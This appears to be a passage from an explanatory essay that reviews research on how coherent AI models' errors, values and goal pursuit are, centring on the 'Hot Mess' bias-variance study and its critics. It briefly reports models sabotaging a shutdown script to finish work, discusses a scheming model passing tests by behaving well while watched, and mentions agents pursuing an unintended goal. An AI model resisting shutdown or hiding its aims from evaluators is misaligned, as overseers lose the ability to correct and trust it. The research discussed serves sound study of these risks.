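Ann counts as rational because either choice serves her equally well when Ben also plays at random.

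## What tests of AI systems show

Sohl-Dickstein based his view of AI incoherence partly on a survey he ran in 2023. Four people listed a total of 60 machine learning models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five people then ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein didn't tell any of the participants his hypothesis.

One group of raters judged the intelligence of various living creatures, AI models and organisations, and another group judged their coherence. In all three categories, the entities rated more intelligent tended to be rated less coherent. Raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, perhaps because the coherence question combined several ideas. In the wording reprinted by Hägele and colleagues, raters had to consider how well one could explain an entity's behaviour as pursuing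 a single fixed utility function, which is close to azsantosk's definition of rationality. They also had to consider how far the entity was from being a "hot mess of self-undermining behavior". A well-run charity with forty unrelated projects might do badly on the first criterion but well on the second, because its projects don't interfere with each other.

Sohl-Dickstein treated the survey as a pilot. He also suggested that people may judge smarter entities to be less consistent because their plans are harder to follow. If so, the survey measured how well people understand an entity rather than how consistent its actions are.

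Researchers have since tested AI systems directly, but their tests measure different kinds of predictability. Suppose a model recommends an early train to someone asking about a trip to Leeds. An observer may want to know whether it would recommend the same train if the person asked again, whether it would do so if they reworded the question, or whether it would also favour early departures when booking flights. A model that always gives the same answer to the same question may still change its answer with the wording, and neither repeating nor rewording the question shows what it will do in another task.

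### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues, who include Sohl-Dickstein, studied repeated attempts. When a model does something its makers didn't intend, they wanted to know whether it does the same wrong thing each time. They split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. A clock that is always ten minutes fast has bias, but anyone who knows about the error can still work out the right time. A clock that is sometimes fast and sometimes slow has variance.

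The measure that Hägele and colleagues care about is

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

with both quantities added up over all the questions before dividing. A score of 0 means that the model repeats its mistakes exactly. A score of 1 means that its mistakes have no consistent part.

Suppose a model answers a multiple-choice question 30 times, and the right answer is A. One version of the calculation, based on the Brier score, takes the difference between the model's answer and the right answer for each option, squares it and adds the results. A wrong answer therefore scores 2, one point for not choosing A and one for choosing another option.

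| Answers in 30 attempts | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B every time | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0 | 0 |
| A 12 times, B 18 times | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| A 12 times, B, C and D 6 times each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| A 27 times, B 3 times | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 |

In the second row, the average answer is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B, so bias² is (1 − 0.4)² + (0 − 0.6)² = 0.72. The model is wrong in 60% of its attempts, and each wrong answer counts as an error of 2, so the average error is 1.2. The remaining 0.48 is variance. The model in the third row is wrong just as often but spreads its mistakes over three options, so its error-incoherence is higher. The model in the last row is nearly always right and has the highest error-incoherence. If a model's wrong answers to a question are all the same, its error-incoherence on that question equals its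 share of right answers.

Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version with logarithms instead of squares, and found similar patterns with both versions. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and the open model family Qwen3. All date from 2025, and much more capable systems have appeared since.

The models answered science questions from the GPQA benchmark and general-knowledge questions from the MMLU benchmark. They answered each question 30 times, three times with each of ten sets of worked examples, so the answers reflect small changes in the surrounding text as well as chance. The Claude and OpenAI models could also give a probability for each option, which let them show uncertainty without switching answers. On SWE-bench, where models fix faults in real software, the researchers ran each of 500 tasks 30 times and recorded which automatic checks the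 code passed. They also asked safety questions, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

As the models reasoned longer or took more actions, variance made up a larger share of their error. This held across the question sets and the software tasks, and Hägele and colleagues consider it their most robust result.

Models reason longer about harder questions, so difficulty could have explained the link between longer reasoning and incoherence. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the attempts at each question by median length. Accuracy was about the same in both groups, but error-incoherence was substantially higher in the longer attempts. This doesn't prove that long reasoning makes a model erratic, because a model may also reason longer when it has lost track of the problem.

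Another result fits that explanation. When the researchers allowed a model more reasoning, its accuracy improved and its error-incoherence fell slightly, except in Sonnet 4. If length itself caused the incoherence, allowing longer reasoning should have increased it.

Among Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest questions, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy. Two other model families, Gemma 3 and Llama 3, mostly followed the same pattern, except that larger Llama 3 models did not make less consistent errors on the hardest MMLU questions.

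Averaging several answers reduces variance but not bias. In an experiment with o4-mini, the variance of the average was inversely proportional to the number of answers, up to 32. If the model in the third row of the table averaged four answers at a time, its variance would fall from 0.72 to 0.18 and its error-incoherence from 0.60 to 0.27. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent that has already sent an email or deleted a file can't average over several attempts.

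Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate an optimiser, a program that moves in short steps to the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. The networks had between 47,000 and 5 million parameters and were trained on thousands of the program's runs. They then took 2,048 steps from each of 4,096 starting points. As the networks got larger, they finished closer to the lowest point, but their bias fell faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues infer that the networks learned the right goal sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

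However, each network always took the step it rated most probable, so it would have taken the same walk every time it started from the same point. The variance here therefore seems to reflect differences between starting points. A forecaster who knew the starting point could have predicted the whole walk by running a copy of the network.

### The dispute over what the measure means

Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the consistent pursuit of a goal that nobody trained the AI to pursue. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* criticises their measure, their reporting of the results and this conclusion.

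The measure is the share of the error that comes from variance, so it doesn't depend on how much error there is. In the post's example, a model has a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. The model is almost perfect, but it counts as extremely incoherent because nearly all of its error is variance. A broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. The same thing happens in the first and last rows of the table.

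One of the researchers accepted the point about the broken model but still found low bias reassuring, because a model with mostly random errors is less likely to pursue the same bad outcome across many copies or over a long time. The team also accepted that "incoherence" had misled readers. A member suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency", and the revised paper uses "error-incoherence", which resolves the confusion over words. The results therefore concern something narrower than azsantosk's definition, since a model could give the same answer to every question on every attempt while its answers to different questions fit no single purpose.

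Bias can only be measured against a known right answer, so the measure misses goals that the test doesn't reveal. The post criticises the paper for more or less assuming away scheming. The researchers replied that a schemer would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That is true once the schemer acts, but while it is behaving well to pass the test, it makes no errors to divide into bias and variance. The business partner who stays honest until stealing pays better would pass in the same way.

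A commenter on the post added that good players of some games vary their moves on purpose, as Ann does in matching pennies. The measure would count this variation as error if researchers chose one move as the right answer. This limits the method's use in negotiation or security, but not on the exam questions, which have fixed answers.

The post argues that the paper's abstract emphasised the settings in which larger models were more incoherent, although in most experiments incoherence stayed the same or fell as models grew. In one test of Gemma 3, error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five groups of questions and rose only slightly on the hardest. Hägele and colleagues replied that the overall result depends on how one weighs the experiments, and their revised summary calls the relationship between size and incoherence "inconsistent". They also conceded that parts of the original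 summary overstated what the results mean for alignment.

Another commenter argued that the results are still weak evidence. Some people expect an AI's general abilities to develop faster than its grasp of what its makers want. Such an AI would be good at achieving things but have the wrong aim, so it should fail in the same direction each time. If advanced models instead fail in scattered ways, that counts a little against this expectation. The post's author replied that both bias and variance should shrink as models improve, and that scheming is possible whichever shrinks faster.

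*The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the single figure also combines failures that have different causes and need different remedies. A forecaster may be able to predict a failure with a known cause, even when it looks random in an average.

### Asking newer models the same question twenty times

No published study seems to have repeated the full experiment with models from 2026. The closest is *An Investigation of Model Coherence* by Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), who applied other common measures of consistency to Hägele and colleagues' data. Most of these measures showed the opposite trend, with consistency rising as models improved.

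Both trends can appear in the same data. The model in the second row of the table gives matching answers in 52% of pairs of attempts (0.4² + 0.6²), and the model in the last row does so in 82%. The last model is more consistent by this measure, but its error-incoherence is also higher, at 0.90 compared with 0.40. Graham and colleagues point out that the error-incoherence measure can count all of a model's error as variance whenever its most common answer is correct. A model can therefore seem to become less coherent as it improves and becomes easier to predict.

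Their own test starts from the observation that a coherent agent can also vary its answers. The question may be ambiguous. For example, researchers found that models sometimes sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their work, but this largely stopped once the instructions made clear that shutdown took priority. The agent may also not care which answer it gives. Some models seem to prefer saving citizens of certain countries, but when other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

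Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short, clear questions about matters that were high-stakes or had an obvious good answer. They put each question to a model 20 times. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, sorted the replies into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together, grouping different wordings of the same position. Each question's score is the Shannon entropy of the shares of replies taking each position, calculated with natural logarithms. If all 20 replies agree, the score is 0. If 19 agree and one contradicts them, it is 0.20. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 0.06. Depending on the model, all 20 replies took the same position on between 71% and 94% of the questions.

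Models that had received extra training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour did much worse, with average scores 0.10 to 0.85 higher (higher is worse). When asked to describe itself, GPT-4.1 took the same position each time, but a version trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of what it was. Another version, whose extra training matched details of Adolf Hitler's life, was as likely to answer "Hitler" to "Who am I?" as to "Who are you?". Researchers use such models as stand-ins for AI with a consistent bad goal, but these results suggest that some of them have no consistent goal. The two least coherent versions had also lost 16 and 20 points on a mathematics test, so general damage may explain part of their inconsistency. In one set of models, mixing ordinary examples into the extra training restored coherence.

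Graham and colleagues designed their questions so that only glaring contradictions would count, and they don't claim to have shown that the leading models are coherent. The questions were also short and required no actions, so the results provide little evidence about Hägele and colleagues' most robust finding, which concerns long reasoning and long series of actions. In a smaller test of wording, Graham and colleagues asked 20 factual questions neutrally, with a promised reward or with a threat. The leading models again did extremely well, and the specially trained ones did poorly.

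### Whether a model's choices fit one utility function

In a 2025 study called *Utility Engineering*, Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tested whether a language model's answers to different questions serve a single purpose. They gave models thousands of choices between two outcomes, drawn from 510 outcomes in 30 categories, then looked for a utility function that would explain the choices, allowing for noise. The fit improved steadily as models grew, and the researchers concluded that coherent values emerge with scale.

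Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubted that a good fit to a fixed set of choices shows so much. An observer wants to know whether the same values will explain new choices, so the researchers took outcomes from the same set and made them gradually better or worse. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model would rather have a village school receive 100 books than have the town clock repaired. It should also prefer 1,000 books to the repair. If it prefers 1,000 books to 100, and 100 books to the repair, but the repair to 1,000 books, its preferences form a cycle like Mr S.'s.

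One test used 100 outcomes that had passed several checks, each written in seven versions from least to most desirable. Each model compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each, with the pair shown in each order half the time. This gives 3,000 series per model, each recording how often the model chose the seven versions of one outcome over the same alternative. A series passes if the model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

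| Model | Series that pass without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The largest model was less coherent than the mid-sized one, with or without reasoning, so coherence did not rise steadily with size. Letting a model reason improved coherence more than making it larger did. This is consistent with Hägele and colleagues' result about long reasoning. They found the inconsistency in attempts that ran longer than usual, while allowing more reasoning tended to help slightly.

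The test is so strict that a model can fail it by chance. In 20 trials per version, a model fails a series if it chooses one version 10 times and the next, slightly better one 9 times. A model can also pass without having any values. If it always took whichever outcome came first, it would choose each version exactly half the time, so its rate of choosing them would never fall. For reasons like these, Ajayi and colleagues also used other measures of the trend, and still judged that even the most capable models were significantly incoherent.

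*Utility Engineering* measures how well one set of choices fits together, and *Incoherent Values?* measures whether the pattern extends to slightly altered options. Neither shows what a model will do in a real task. Graham and colleagues cite two other studies, both from 2026, that looked at this. In one, the values a model expressed depended heavily on the task it was doing. In the other, models' stated preferences did not predict their behaviour on real tasks. A utility function fitted to a model's stated choices may therefore be a poor guide to its actions.

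A model's beliefs can also be inconsistent in a regular way. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether seven models' probabilities obey the law of total probability. Suppose a model puts the chance of a storm at 30%, and the chance of a late train at 80% in a storm and 10% otherwise. It should put the overall chance of a late train at 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 31%. If it answers 40% when asked directly, its beliefs are inconsistent by 9 percentage points.

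Two of the seven models were consistent to within about 2 points on average. Others had larger inconsistencies that persisted when the researchers reworded the question. Averaging more answers wouldn't remove those errors, but an observer could learn to expect them, just as a forecaster can learn to expect the decoy effect in people. Large inconsistencies were also a useful warning, because within each model the answers with them were two to five times as far from the truth as the consistent ones.

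### Repeated attempts at practical tasks

Agents that use tools and take many steps have more chances to diverge than models that answer questions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues distinguish several properties that an average success rate hides in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). Consistency is whether an agent does the same thing when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it copes with a reworded request or a faulty tool. They use "predictability" only for whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results, for example whether it succeeds in 80% of the tasks where it claims to be 80% sure.

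They score the consistency of an agent's results on each task as

(2p − 1)²

where p is the share of attempts that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. An agent that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. Across 15 models released over 24 months, recent gains in ability brought only small improvements in overall reliability.

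How consistent agents appear also depends on how much detail is compared. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) reports 1,140 runs of six models on 19 tasks, such as scheduling and retrieving data. The agents mostly picked the same tools in the same order, with an average consistency of 0.87 out of 1, but the details they entered into those tools were less consistent, at 0.69. An observer might therefore correctly predict that an agent will open a calendar and send an invitation, but not the time it will propose.

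Consistent behaviour usually goes with correct answers. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) finds this link in all four models it covers, over 8,000 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most accurate, used an average of 2.3 different sequences of actions for the same question, compared with 4.2 for Llama 3.1 70B. On the hardest questions, though, the link reversed for three of the four models under one scoring method. Consistency on those questions was more often a sign that the model had settled on a wrong approach.

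*Capable but Unreliable* (2026) attributes capable agents' failures on long tasks to chance variation in their choices. Successful runs of a task tend to follow a similar route, even when different models produce them. Chance variation carries an agent away from that route, and the drift builds up gradually instead of starting with one early mistake. The pattern held in all 11 model families in the study. It agrees with Hägele and colleagues' suggestion that variance accumulates over a series of actions unless something corrects it.

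Some of the newest models still get quite different results when they repeat a task. *ScienceIDE* (2026) sets agents 85 tasks in scientific software. On repeated attempts, Gemini had both successes and failures on 33 of the tasks, Kimi on 29 and Astra on 8. In *ChiProgramBench* (2026), agents rebuild electronic circuits after experimenting on their pins. GPT-6 Astra's scores on two attempts at the same task differed by an average of 15.4 percentage points, and Claude Opus 5.5's by 16.0. When the agents had guidance about what the circuit did, the gaps fell to 11.0 and 7.1 points. These figures are rough because there were only 18 tasks, with two attempts at each. Two other models had very small gaps, but only because they scored close to zero both times.

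Failures that look varied can also follow a pattern. *Memphis* (2026) is a case study of a simulated task that involved finding lights and stands to put them on. The mistakes of an agent called Sol depended on the random seed, the number that sets up a particular run. With seed 11 it finished the wiring too late in all three rounds of testing, with seed 13 it stopped looking for lights, and with seed 14 it improvised the stands. The agent would seem erratic to someone who saw only the mixture of failures, but an observer who knew the seed could have forecast each mistake after the first round. The study covers only one task, but it shows that measured variance depends on which circumstances the observer treats as the same.

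### Pursuing a goal for hours

A model can also be consistent without putting much of its ability into its goal. Tom Everitt and colleagues tested this in 2025, treating goal-directedness as how fully a model uses its abilities towards a goal, rather than how well the goal predicts its behaviour. They estimated a language model's abilities from small subtasks, then checked whether it used them on a larger task that needed them. If the subtasks imply that a model could score 80 on the full task but it scores 60, the shortfall can't be due to a lack of the abilities the subtasks measured. Most models fell short in this way, and urging them to try harder made only a moderate difference. A model's goal-directedness was fairly similar across tasks, so measuring it on one task allowed a rough forecast for others.

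Several commenters on the "Hot Mess" debate thought it odd to suggest that AI is becoming less coherent when companies are competing to build systems that can carry out longer projects. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this ability by a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In METR's January 2026 figures, the horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, although a correction in March reduced the values for recent models by up to 20%. In May METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

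Longer horizons are compatible with Hägele and colleagues' results, because a model can make fewer errors on long tasks while a growing share of the remaining errors comes from variance. A time horizon also does not show whether a model is predictable on repeated attempts. A model that completes half of the tasks of some length may complete the same half every time. Its consistency on Rabanser and colleagues' scale would then be 1, and an observer who had seen one attempt at each task could forecast the next attempt perfectly. If the model instead had an even chance at every task, its consistency would be 0 and the observer's forecasts would be no better than a coin toss.

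In August 2026 METR reported on a failure in which hundreds of AI agents worked together towards a goal their developers had not intended. The failure looked more like the pursuit of a wrong goal than like scattered error.
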